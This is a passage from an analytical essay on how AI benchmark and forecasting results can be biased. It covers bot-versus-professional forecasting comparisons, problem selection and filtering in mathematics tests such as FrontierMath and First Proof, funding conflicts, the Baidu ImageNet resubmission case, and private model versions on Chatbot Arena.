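Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through lucky guesses on the 99 used for the comparison. It then combined each team's forecasts into one.

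Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' lead in every season:

| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

These points come from the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus subtracts one forecaster's log score from another's and multiplies by 100. If the professionals gave 70% to the actual outcome of a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead over the bots would mean that the bots gave it about 57%. A 0.26-point lead would mean that the bots gave it about 69.8%, a difference too small to matter for almost any decision.

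The summer lead was also far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the teams are equal. In spring, the 95% interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots, and Metaculus warned readers not to mistake an inconclusive result for a tie. The large drop since 2025 is much better supported, because the intervals for the seasons before and after it are far from overlapping.

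In the spring results, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the bots often led by more when they were ahead, so the average came out nearly level. Metaculus had used the average since the series began. An organiser who could choose the measure afterwards could have reported either a clear human victory or near parity.

"The bots" can also mean different things. In summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every individual bot. These results are compatible with a bot winning the Cup, because many bots enter, the professionals' team does not, and winning a single season takes both skill and luck. The Cup established that an AI system can win an open contest, but the comparison with the professionals is a better guide to the typical accuracy of the best systems.

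### Copying the crowd

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, runs a continuous test called ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generates the rest from databases. The institute's earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026, the institute judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up.

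Forecasters answering the market questions can see the market price, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench would have scored better by copying that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. Forecasters can't see the outcome in advance, but they can use other people's forecasts of it, so a high score may partly reflect the crowd's skill.

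Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises the related objection that an AI anchored to market prices will overreact whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the answer. Its own evidence that people are still ahead of AI comes from a small sample of client work. It also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, which no longer holds after the two 2026 seasons.

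### Forecasts about AI progress

People can also register forecasts about AI itself. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about threats to humanity. Participants predicted the scores AI would reach on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). They also predicted when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

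By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had thought the AI results unlikely:

| What happened | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
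| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists did better on all four outcomes. The Olympiad result alone makes the odds that they had the sounder view of AI 3.7 times higher (8.6 ÷ 2.3). The four outcomes were not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove them all, so the combined factor is much lower than the 65 or so that independence would give.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in some other technologies, so quoting only the AI questions would be cherry-picking. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual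 forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### Whether a result should surprise anyone

After a result, it is hard to remember how likely it seemed beforehand. A company can present Olympiad gold as a shock, and a sceptic can reply that everyone saw it coming. The 2022 forecasts settle part of that argument, since they show that well-informed people thought gold by 2025 was improbable. But AI progressed for three more years before the contest, so only forecasts collected shortly before it could show whether gold was still a surprise.

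Suppose that before a ten-problem test like First Proof's, forecasters give a 60% chance to a score between four and six and a 5% chance to nine or more. If the system then scores five, the result is about what informed people expected, however enthusiastically its developer announces it. A score of nine should make them revise their view of the system or check for a leak. First Proof's contributors estimated only how hard the problems were. A forecast of the systems' scores would have shown directly whether the results were surprising.

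A list of forecasts also records the capabilities that AI did not reach, but the wording of each forecast has to match the claim. Metaculus' *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros* resolves yes if this happens in even one forecasting tournament before 2030, and forecasters put the chance at 98%. Bots with a 30% chance of winning each tournament would have about a 97% chance of winning at least one out of ten, so people who expect professionals to win most tournaments can agree with the high forecast.

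### Choosing, wording and settling the questions

Even though forecasters can't choose the outcome, someone still chooses the questions. Tournaments favour questions that resolve within months, because organisers and entrants want results soon. A system that forecasts quarterly car deliveries well may be much worse at judging the effects of a new law. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. The article put conditional questions first among the remaining challenges, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. If one party wins, nobody can observe what the market would have done under the other, so half of the forecast can't be scored.

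Careful wording doesn't prevent every dispute. In 2025 users of the prediction market Polymarket argued over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit, after he appeared in a black jacket that only some reporters called a suit. Alexander complains of people gaming resolution criteria. The opportunity to do this gives forecasters a reason to study a question's wording instead of the event. Organisers can cancel a faulty question, as Metaculus does, but they should decide without considering who would gain.

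The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe tournaments as poorly suited to the risk of human extinction, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The institute's 2022 results support this, since participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. So far, a good record of forecasting benchmark scores is little help in deciding whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust.

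The institute later tried to find better stand-ins by bringing together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. One group put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Both sides therefore commit in advance to what would count as evidence, although they must still wait for the questions to resolve.

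The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament also resolves in 2030. One is whether artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) will exist by then. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The organisers had no agreed test for it, so the answer depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that it exists. This gives a definite result, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's judgement as well as the technology. A benchmark score avoids relying on one person's opinion but covers a much narrower ability than the one in dispute.

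## Who selects the problems, and how the choice biases the score

Even in a forecasting tournament, where entrants can't control the outcomes, the organisers choose the questions. Someone also chooses the problems in every test of AI, and that choice can affect the score more than the choice of model does. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom picked for their difficulty and interest, but it proposed answers to 82 of the 200 that Jenne and colleagues drew at random from recent papers.

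A score is biased if it is systematically higher or lower than the score the system would get on the problems the reader cares about, so the same list of problems can be fair for one reader and biased for another. For example, a list of famous conjectures will make a system look useless to a mathematician who only wants help with routine lemmas.

| Selector | Likely bias | Real case |
|---|---|---|
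| The developer | Too high, because it can pick problems its system solves | OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 |
| Invited experts | Too low if they look for problems that defeat AI, too high if they need short and tidy ones | First Proof |
| A prize committee | Too low for years, because it picks the hardest famous problems | The Clay Mathematics Institute's list |
| A random draw | None for the collection it comes from, but the collection may be unusually easy or hard | The 200 conjectures from recent papers |
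| Chance supply | Unknown, but unrelated to any entrant | The protein structures that laboratories happen to finish in time for CASP |

A developer that reports how many problems it attempted can still bias the score through its choice of problems. 新智元's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026) describes OpenAI's October manuscripts as the product of attempts at about 4,000 problems, followed by screening. OpenAI chose those problems itself and could have favoured fields in which its model was already strong. A developer that wants its model to look harmless has the opposite incentive, to choose problems that the model fails.

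Experts usually have no model to promote, but the problems they choose still reflect their tastes. Bloom, who is on the editorial board of FrontierMath: Open Problems, says in the board's published comments for Epoch AI that he expects every mathematician to wonder why some of the problems were included. Daniel Litt, another member, says he doesn't care for some of them.

Practical limits also affect which problems are chosen. Abouzaid and colleagues took their February questions from their own research, with no more than one per person. Most were short lemmas from larger works whose main results they thought no current system could prove, so the questions were probably easier than the research they came from. Their description of the questions as "sampled from the true distribution of questions that mathematicians are currently working on" is therefore too strong.

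Collecting problems by software still involves these choices. RealMath, a test that gathers theorems automatically from new papers, needs short answers that a program can grade. Abouzaid and colleagues note that this skews it towards fields with "constructive" theorems, such as probability and statistics. A random draw from RealMath's collection would have the same skew.

The best protection against favouritism is to take problems from research done for other reasons. CASP does this by using proteins that laboratories chose to study without considering which AI system would do well on them. But these proteins aren't a random sample, so CASP is better for comparing entrants than for estimating a method's accuracy on proteins in general.

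### Filtering out what current models can solve

Organisers often try candidate problems on existing models before settling on a list. Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof* describes this process for the June test from the viewpoint of a mathematician who contributed a problem. The contributors prepared about 20 problems, and the organisers checked whether any was "broken", meaning that a leading model could already solve it or come close. One contributor found that the models could solve his problem once he phrased it suitably.

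This kind of filter can badly distort a comparison. Suppose models A and B each solve 50 of 100 candidate problems, 40 of them in common. The organisers test only A in advance and remove every problem it solves. Of the 50 problems that remain, A solves none and B solves the 10 that only it could solve.

| Problems in the test | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 candidates | 50% | 50% |
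| The 50 that A failed | 0% | 20% |
| The 60 left after removing only those that both solve | 17% | 17% |

A and B are equally good on the full set, but B looks much better on the filtered one. Filtering lowers the scores of models closely related to A almost as much as it lowers A's. If A's next version solves 48 of the problems that A solved and two others, it also solves half of the full set, but it scores only 4% on the filtered one.

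The example assumes that A either always or never solves a given problem. If A had a 50% chance on every problem, filtering on a single trial run would remove about half of them at random, and A would still score about 50% on the rest. A filter lowers a model's score more when the model's results on each problem are more consistent from run to run.

At First Proof the distortion was probably small, because the organisers dropped only two problems at this stage. By First Proof's later count, ProofCouncil solved seven of the ten June problems. If the organisers had kept the two dropped problems and ProofCouncil had solved both, its score would have risen from 70% to 75% (nine out of twelve). *First Proof Second Batch* records that the contributors filtered problems with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which then solved five problems that the ordinary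 ChatGPT 5.5 had failed to solve.

Filtering is legitimate when organisers want to know what new systems can do that older ones couldn't, or want to save referees from reading proofs of problems that everyone solves. It is also a good way to find answers that are already in the literature, which is why First Proof dropped two problems. The filtered score becomes misleading when a reader takes it for a success rate on ordinary research, or uses it to compare the filtering model with a rival. For a fair comparison, organisers can remove only the problems that every entrant solves. Each entrant then loses the same number of successes, so the difference in problems solved stays the same.

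Whatever the reason for filtering, organisers should report which models they used, with what settings and how many attempts, and how many candidate problems they removed. Ideally they would also run the entrants on the removed problems. In the example, B solves 10 of the 50 remaining problems (20%) and 40 of the 50 removed ones, which together give its true score of 50%.

A filter also makes it harder to measure progress from one round to the next. If organisers always exclude problems that the latest models can solve, the problems get harder as the models improve, and the score may not change. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, advises against pooling First Proof's June and October results for a simpler reason: both the problems and the grading scheme had changed.

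### Checkable problems, willing experts and famous questions

Every problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems must have a solution that a program can verify. Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, the third board member, points out that this favours finding counterexamples over proving that something always holds. The list could have included disproving the Riemann hypothesis but not proving it, so the most famous AI result of 2026 could not have earned a point there.

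The requirement can also remove important problems after the organisers have accepted them. Epoch AI's "breakthrough" tier included the problem of finding an algorithm to decide whether changing a single crossing can untie a given knot. Epoch AI dropped it in July because the verifier could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

Bloom thinks the constructions on the list may suit AI especially well, in which case a high score would overstate a system's general mathematical ability. He still defends the format because it tests whether AI can find interesting mathematics without requiring a formal proof. In many fields, writing the formal proof is much harder than finding the mathematics, so a test that requires Lean proofs is likely to understate that ability.

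Numerical answers cause a similar problem. Epoch AI's original *FrontierMath* test uses them because a computer can grade them. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved 32% of the problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that its author, a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, could not get the same model to solve a single recent Olympiad problem, which requires a proof. The author had helped to set contests with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to write creative problems for them. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had given the model far more time to reason than the public version allowed. But the gap was wide enough to make the author doubt that the score was much evidence of skill at proofs.

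Fields whose experts are willing to help are also over-represented. Epoch AI has asked the audience of 3Blue1Brown, a popular mathematics channel, for problems, and the people who respond are unlikely to be representative of mathematicians. First Proof recruited mostly in the United States for its June test, for logistical reasons, although it then balanced the final list by field and location. Gilbert describes a strong sense of "us vs them" among the contributors, some of whom didn't want to lend AI companies extra glory. Mathematicians who feel this most strongly may never volunteer, and if they are concentrated in certain fields, those fields will be missing.

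Choosing famous problems favours older fields. A statistician at Gilbert's workshop suggested that in a young field, stating the problem properly matters more than solving it, whereas mathematicians have kept lists of agreed open problems for decades or centuries. It is unclear whether fame makes a problem harder for AI. Specialists have already tried the obvious approaches, but they have also left a large literature that may help. Bloom observes that AI has so far made progress by combining existing ideas, and famous problems have more of these to combine.

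### The FrontierMath funding dispute of January 2025

Who pays for a test can matter even if the funder doesn't pick the problems. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a private set of very hard problems, written by more than 60 mathematicians. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%. Fortune (2025) reports that earlier models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, had scored less than 2%.

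On the same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. In January an Epoch AI contractor complained about this in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to the post, many mathematicians had not known about the connection, and most people believed that the questions and answers would stay fully private. The contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems secret and had even avoided emailing about them.

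Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the organisation had made a mistake. OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its funder until around o3's launch. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

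- **Ownership.** OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. Epoch AI could test any model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else.
- **Access.** OpenAI had the statements and solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI was still finalising those 50.
- **Disclosure.** Epoch AI had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement and received it only before o3's. Even then, it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

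The statement gave no price, but one commenter used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that the whole benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

The contract doesn't fully explain the secrecy, because it allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI told some of them but not others. In June 2025 its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that it had disclosed the relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked.

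The promise about training didn't satisfy critics, because a company can also gain from a test by trying many versions of a model on the problems and keeping whichever scores best. Unlike its rivals, OpenAI could do this as often as it liked. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed o3's score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it tested o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

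Epoch AI has since published this kind of comparison for a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* separates the model's results by whether OpenAI had the solutions to the problems. Tier 4 contains FrontierMath's hardest problems.

| | OpenAI had the solutions | OpenAI did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and among the hardest problems the model did better on those for which OpenAI had no solutions. GPT-5 Pro showed a similar pattern. It solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were among the 20 Epoch AI had held out.

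This is reassuring about large effects but not small ones. For Tiers 1–3, the 95% interval for the advantage of having the solutions runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points. Epoch AI would need about 390 problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point advantage. The later results also can't settle whether access affected o3's score in 2024.

Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) conceded that the arrangement had reduced confidence in OpenAI's FrontierMath results. For future tests, Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of the problems, give AI companies equal access, tell every contributor who was paying, and name the funders when it released a test. It has largely followed these rules with FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it owns outright. Any company can buy the verifiers, though Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the only buyer. The original FrontierMath remains under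 the old deal, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of it.

### First Proof's donations and conflict rules

First Proof initially had no funding to design or run its test. Its founders agreed not to work or consult for an AI company while they contributed to the project, and none did. The mathematicians who supplied the June problems made a similar promise.

The foundation then asked for donations from companies whose systems it might test. By June it had received unrestricted gifts from Anthropic and OpenAI and expected money from Google's charitable arm. It spends the companies' gifts on creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for each referee, but not on paying its editors or directors. Other funders, including DARPA, the US military's research agency, also supported the October test.

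| | FrontierMath, 2024 | First Proof, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company's money bought | Ownership of the problems and access to most solutions | No ownership or early access |
| Public disclosure | The name on the day of o3's announcement, the terms a month later | In the report that gave the results |
| Who ran the entrant's headline test | OpenAI | The organisers |

First Proof's arrangement is clearly better, but it still has conflicts of interest. Entrants' donations partly fund the referees' pay, although referees can't easily favour a donor when they don't know which system wrote a proof. The organisers do know, and they may worry that a company will stop donating after a bad result. They still published a score of three out of ten for Anthropic's entry in October, which is some evidence that the donations had not made them lenient.

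Employment rules may also become harder to apply as AI companies fund more of mathematics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation have committed $15 million in money and resources to help mathematicians evaluate AI results. According to 新智元, the Simons Foundation will manage the grants, which will fund activities including workshops and conferences. Attending a workshop doesn't make someone an employee or a consultant, so First Proof's rule as written would probably let attendees set problems. Gilbert compares the general situation to drug companies that sponsor researchers or even design the trials of their own drugs.

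People who interpret the results can have conflicts of interest too. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that discusses the June test, discloses that nine of its authors had developed or led work on UCLA's entry. The survey is careful not to exaggerate the scores, but the disclosure was still necessary.

### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy to arrange is a mixed panel. If a developer, a sceptic and an independent mathematician each choose a third of the problems, the organisers can report a separate score for each third. A system that does well only on the developer's third has probably benefited from the developer's selection, which an average of the three scores would hide. A panel drawn from several fields can also catch gaps that a single expert would miss, but it can't represent mathematicians who refuse to take part.

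A random draw is only as fair as the collection it comes from, so the organisers need to publish the sampling frame, which is the full list of problems they draw from, and the rules they used to build it. Otherwise a developer could fill the frame with problems that suit its system and then truthfully say that it had picked from them at random. However, publishing the frame in advance lets developers practise on it. If that is a serious concern, the organisers can instead publish a hash of the list beforehand and reveal the list after the test.

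Sealed reserve problems help detect leaks and special access, as the FrontierMath comparison did. They also let organisers run the same problems on later models, which First Proof can't do once it has published a batch. But outsiders can't find mistakes in problems they can't see. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 others, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share with errors at 42%. Publishing problems helps expose mistakes only if people read them carefully. The first of FrontierMath's public examples contained a faulty formula for four months before anyone reported it.

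Difficulty ratings made before the test, like Epoch AI's tiers, are useful even if they turn out to be wrong, because they stop people from reinterpreting how hard a problem was once AI has solved it. Bloom accepts that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty, and Litt thinks some solutions can only be evaluated in retrospect. It is best to keep the original rating and publish any later reassessment next to it.

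Drawing problems at random is the best way to avoid selection bias when estimating a success rate. To track the frontier, experts should deliberately choose hard problems and keep some of them sealed.

### Evidence that one selector is better than another

A good selector produces a score that predicts how systems will do on problems that nobody selected for the test. Researchers could measure this directly by collecting 1,000 new conjectures, asking several selectors to choose 50 each before any model has seen them, and then running the same systems on all 1,000 with the same budget.

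If a system solved 30% of the whole pool, it would usually score within about 12 points of that on a random draw of 50 problems, so a score of 24% would be unremarkable. If it scored 8% on the experts' 50, their selection would be too hard to estimate the general rate, though it might still rank the systems in the right order. The result of a single trial could be due to luck, so the researchers would need to repeat it with new pools and new models.

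The 2026 tests don't provide this evidence, because each selector worked from a different pool. The experiment would also need someone to judge thousands of answers. If the researchers saved money by using only conjectures that a computer can check, they would bring back one of the biases they were trying to measure. They could instead save money by having experts grade a random sample of the answers.

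A smaller experiment could test whether organisers judge problems differently after AI has solved them. Epoch AI removed two open problems as insufficiently notable or publishable when AI-generated solutions to them already existed. A new panel could rate every problem ever listed without being told which ones AI had solved. If the panel rated those two near the bottom, the removals were probably fair. If it rated them no lower than the problems Epoch AI kept, the solutions probably influenced the decision.

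## How entrants can still choose their best result

Even if organisers choose the problems fairly, an entrant may still control how many times it tries, which version of its system it submits, who grades the answers and whether it takes part. OpenAI disclosed in February that it had picked the best of several attempts at some First Proof problems. Without such disclosure, outsiders usually struggle to detect these choices.

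### Repeated submission: Baidu and ImageNet

In the ImageNet challenge, programs identified objects in photographs. Teams sent their answers to a server that held the correct labels and returned a score, and the rules allowed two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48 submissions.

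Baidu claimed an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015), so a small unfair advantage could decide the order. The organisers explained that extra submissions let a team pick the best-scoring of many nearly identical programs and use the test data to decide which methods to develop next. They asked Baidu not to take part for 12 months. In a message signed by Ren Wu, the team apologised for exceeding the submission limit. Baidu held an inquiry and dismissed Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

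Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the server returns exact scores. An entrant can change one answer at a time and resubmit. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. After at most 1,001 submissions, the entrant knows every answer without having solved any of the questions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a quicker attack. The entrant submits random guesses, discards those that score below 50%, and combines the rest by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, 200 random submissions raise the score to about 55%. The entrant has learned nothing about the task and would still score 50% on new questions.

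Limiting submissions helps, but the gain from this attack grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so cutting them from 200 to 50 only halves it. Rounding the scores helps only if the rounding is coarse. With 4,000 labels, the server would have to round to steps of more than about 1.6 percentage points, but Kaggle, which hosts such contests, rounded to five decimal places. Kaggle also keeps part of the hidden data for the final ranking, which protects the prize but not the public ranking during the contest.

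Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, shows an entrant a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so small lucky changes reveal almost nothing. Extra accounts weaken this defence. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so organisers would need about 30 times as much if an entrant had 30 accounts.

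Repeated testing seems to distort results less in practice than in theory. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, studied more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence that repeated submissions had substantially inflated the scores, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, by Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), trained 36,000 models and compared choosing their settings on the test itself with choosing them on separate data. Using the test gave a real advantage, but for 20 of 24 combinations of model type and test, it was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

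The rankings also barely changed, as long as every model had the same privilege. At ImageNet, Baidu took a privilege that its rivals did not have, so the organisers were right to say that its results were not directly comparable with those of its rivals.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

A submission limit doesn't stop entrants from choosing their best result if the organisers permit private tests. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models by scores calculated from the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested several unreleased versions there and published only their preferred version's score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate ranking for vision.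 Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

If a company publishes the best score among several versions, that score will usually be too high even when the versions are equally good. Suppose each version has a true score of 1,200, and chance variation in the votes gives its measured score a standard deviation of σ points. The expected best score among N versions is 1,200 + σe, where e is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For two versions, e is 1/√π, or about 0.56.

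| Versions tested | Expected excess if σ = 10 | Expected excess if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

These noise levels are realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, which implies a σ of about 10, and four times as many votes would halve it. LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores differed by no more than ordinary noise. They were right, but a company exploits ordinary noise when it publishes the best of several scores.

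The two sides disagree widely about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures. In their summary, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points in a simulation, but in their detailed account, 20 versions add about 50. LMArena replied that the 100-point figure depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the last figure in the table.

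The excess also shrinks as people vote on the released model. If the site pools old and new votes, the excess halves once there are as many new votes as old ones, and falls to a tenth once there are nine times as many.

When the versions really differ, part of the gain from choosing the best one is real. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. But the version voters like best may not be the one released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added Meta's public version.

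Private tests also give companies users' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the Arena.

Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and the operators were defending their own site. LMArena said that any company could test private versions and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

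As of April 30, 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let companies test several private versions of a model. Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company can withdraw an unreleased model from testing, but it can't stop the test of a public model once it begins. These rules remove much of the luck from a released model's score, but readers still don't learn how many versions lost. Willison made a similar complaint about the operators' first reply in 2025, because the missing scores would help people judge how well a company builds models. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and cap private testing, for example at three versions at a time.

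### Small leads and lucky winners

Even a reader who knew the number of hidden versions would not know how far to discount a score, because versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions raise the lead needed for convincing evidence by the same amount as 5 to 19 independent versions would, depending on how similar the related versions are.

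They also examined 394 cases on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, in which one company's model placed just above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if nobody had tested anything in private. A published margin of error would have shown readers that nearly all of these leads were unconvincing.

Luck can inflate the top score even if every entrant submits only once, because readers look at whichever entry ranked first. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks with 173 entries. The two leaders each scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate was 0.9 points too high. The median new record in 2025 beat the old one by only 0.8 points. Keeping the questions secret would not help, because the excess comes from having too few of them. Organisers can halve it by using about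 four times as many questions, or they can retest the leaders on new ones.

### Choosing the grader: the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an AI system had earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both systems solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. Neither company had any say in the problems. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade each of its proofs independently and agree on the score.

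OpenAI's score of 35 was exactly the threshold for gold, so it would have missed the gold medal with one point fewer. OpenAI published its proofs, so other mathematicians could check the grading. Choosing a friendly grader would be a bigger worry in a test of medical advice, for example, where experts can reasonably disagree about an answer.

OpenAI could also have withheld a poor score, since it had not entered officially. Terence Tao compared this to a team leader who submits only the best of six students' solutions to each problem, or silently withdraws the team if none is good enough. Students who might not reach bronze under the normal rules could then reliably reach gold. Tao declined to comment on any AI company's self-reported competition result unless the company had disclosed its method beforehand.

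The companies' announcements led to a dispute over timing. OpenAI announced its result on a Saturday, after the closing ceremony, and Google waited until Monday. Mikhail Samin, who criticised OpenAI publicly, said that the companies working with the Olympiad had agreed on July 16 to announce nothing before July 28. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company had consulted a member of the Olympiad's board, who asked it only to wait until after the ceremony. Brown also said that the Olympiad had earlier invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean, which OpenAI declined, but never to one in ordinary language.

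Samin quoted someone involved who thought OpenAI could have joined the official arrangement if it had asked. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google had waited for official verification, as the board originally asked, and had then received permission to announce. These accounts can all be true, because a company outside the arrangement might not have known what the others had agreed.

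The Olympiad could have avoided most of this by registering every AI entrant beforehand, grading them all itself and publishing every score on the same day. Official grading alone does not require a company to reveal a bad result.

### Staying out

A company gains more from the freedom to withdraw if it can decide after seeing its grade. Suppose many systems each solve 50% of problems on average. Their makers see the grades on a ten-problem test and withdraw any system that solved fewer than seven. Only about 17% of the systems remain, and they solved 7.4 problems on average, so the published scores make them look much better than they are.

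If the companies must instead commit before the problems appear, those that enter will still average five. When systems differ in ability, companies with weaker ones may not enter, and the published scores will be accurate for each entrant but overstate the ability of the industry as a whole.

A system's absence from a test doesn't always mean it is weak. First Proof's June test admitted only public models, so its top score may have understated what the strongest existing systems could do. Castelvecchi expected companies that had stayed out to try the problems informally after publication. They could then announce only good results.

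Organisers who want to include private systems have to give up some control. CASP asks only for predictions, so its organisers can't count how many predictions a team made and discarded. First Proof's organisers can see everything that entrants' systems do during the test.

### When the choice of system understates ability

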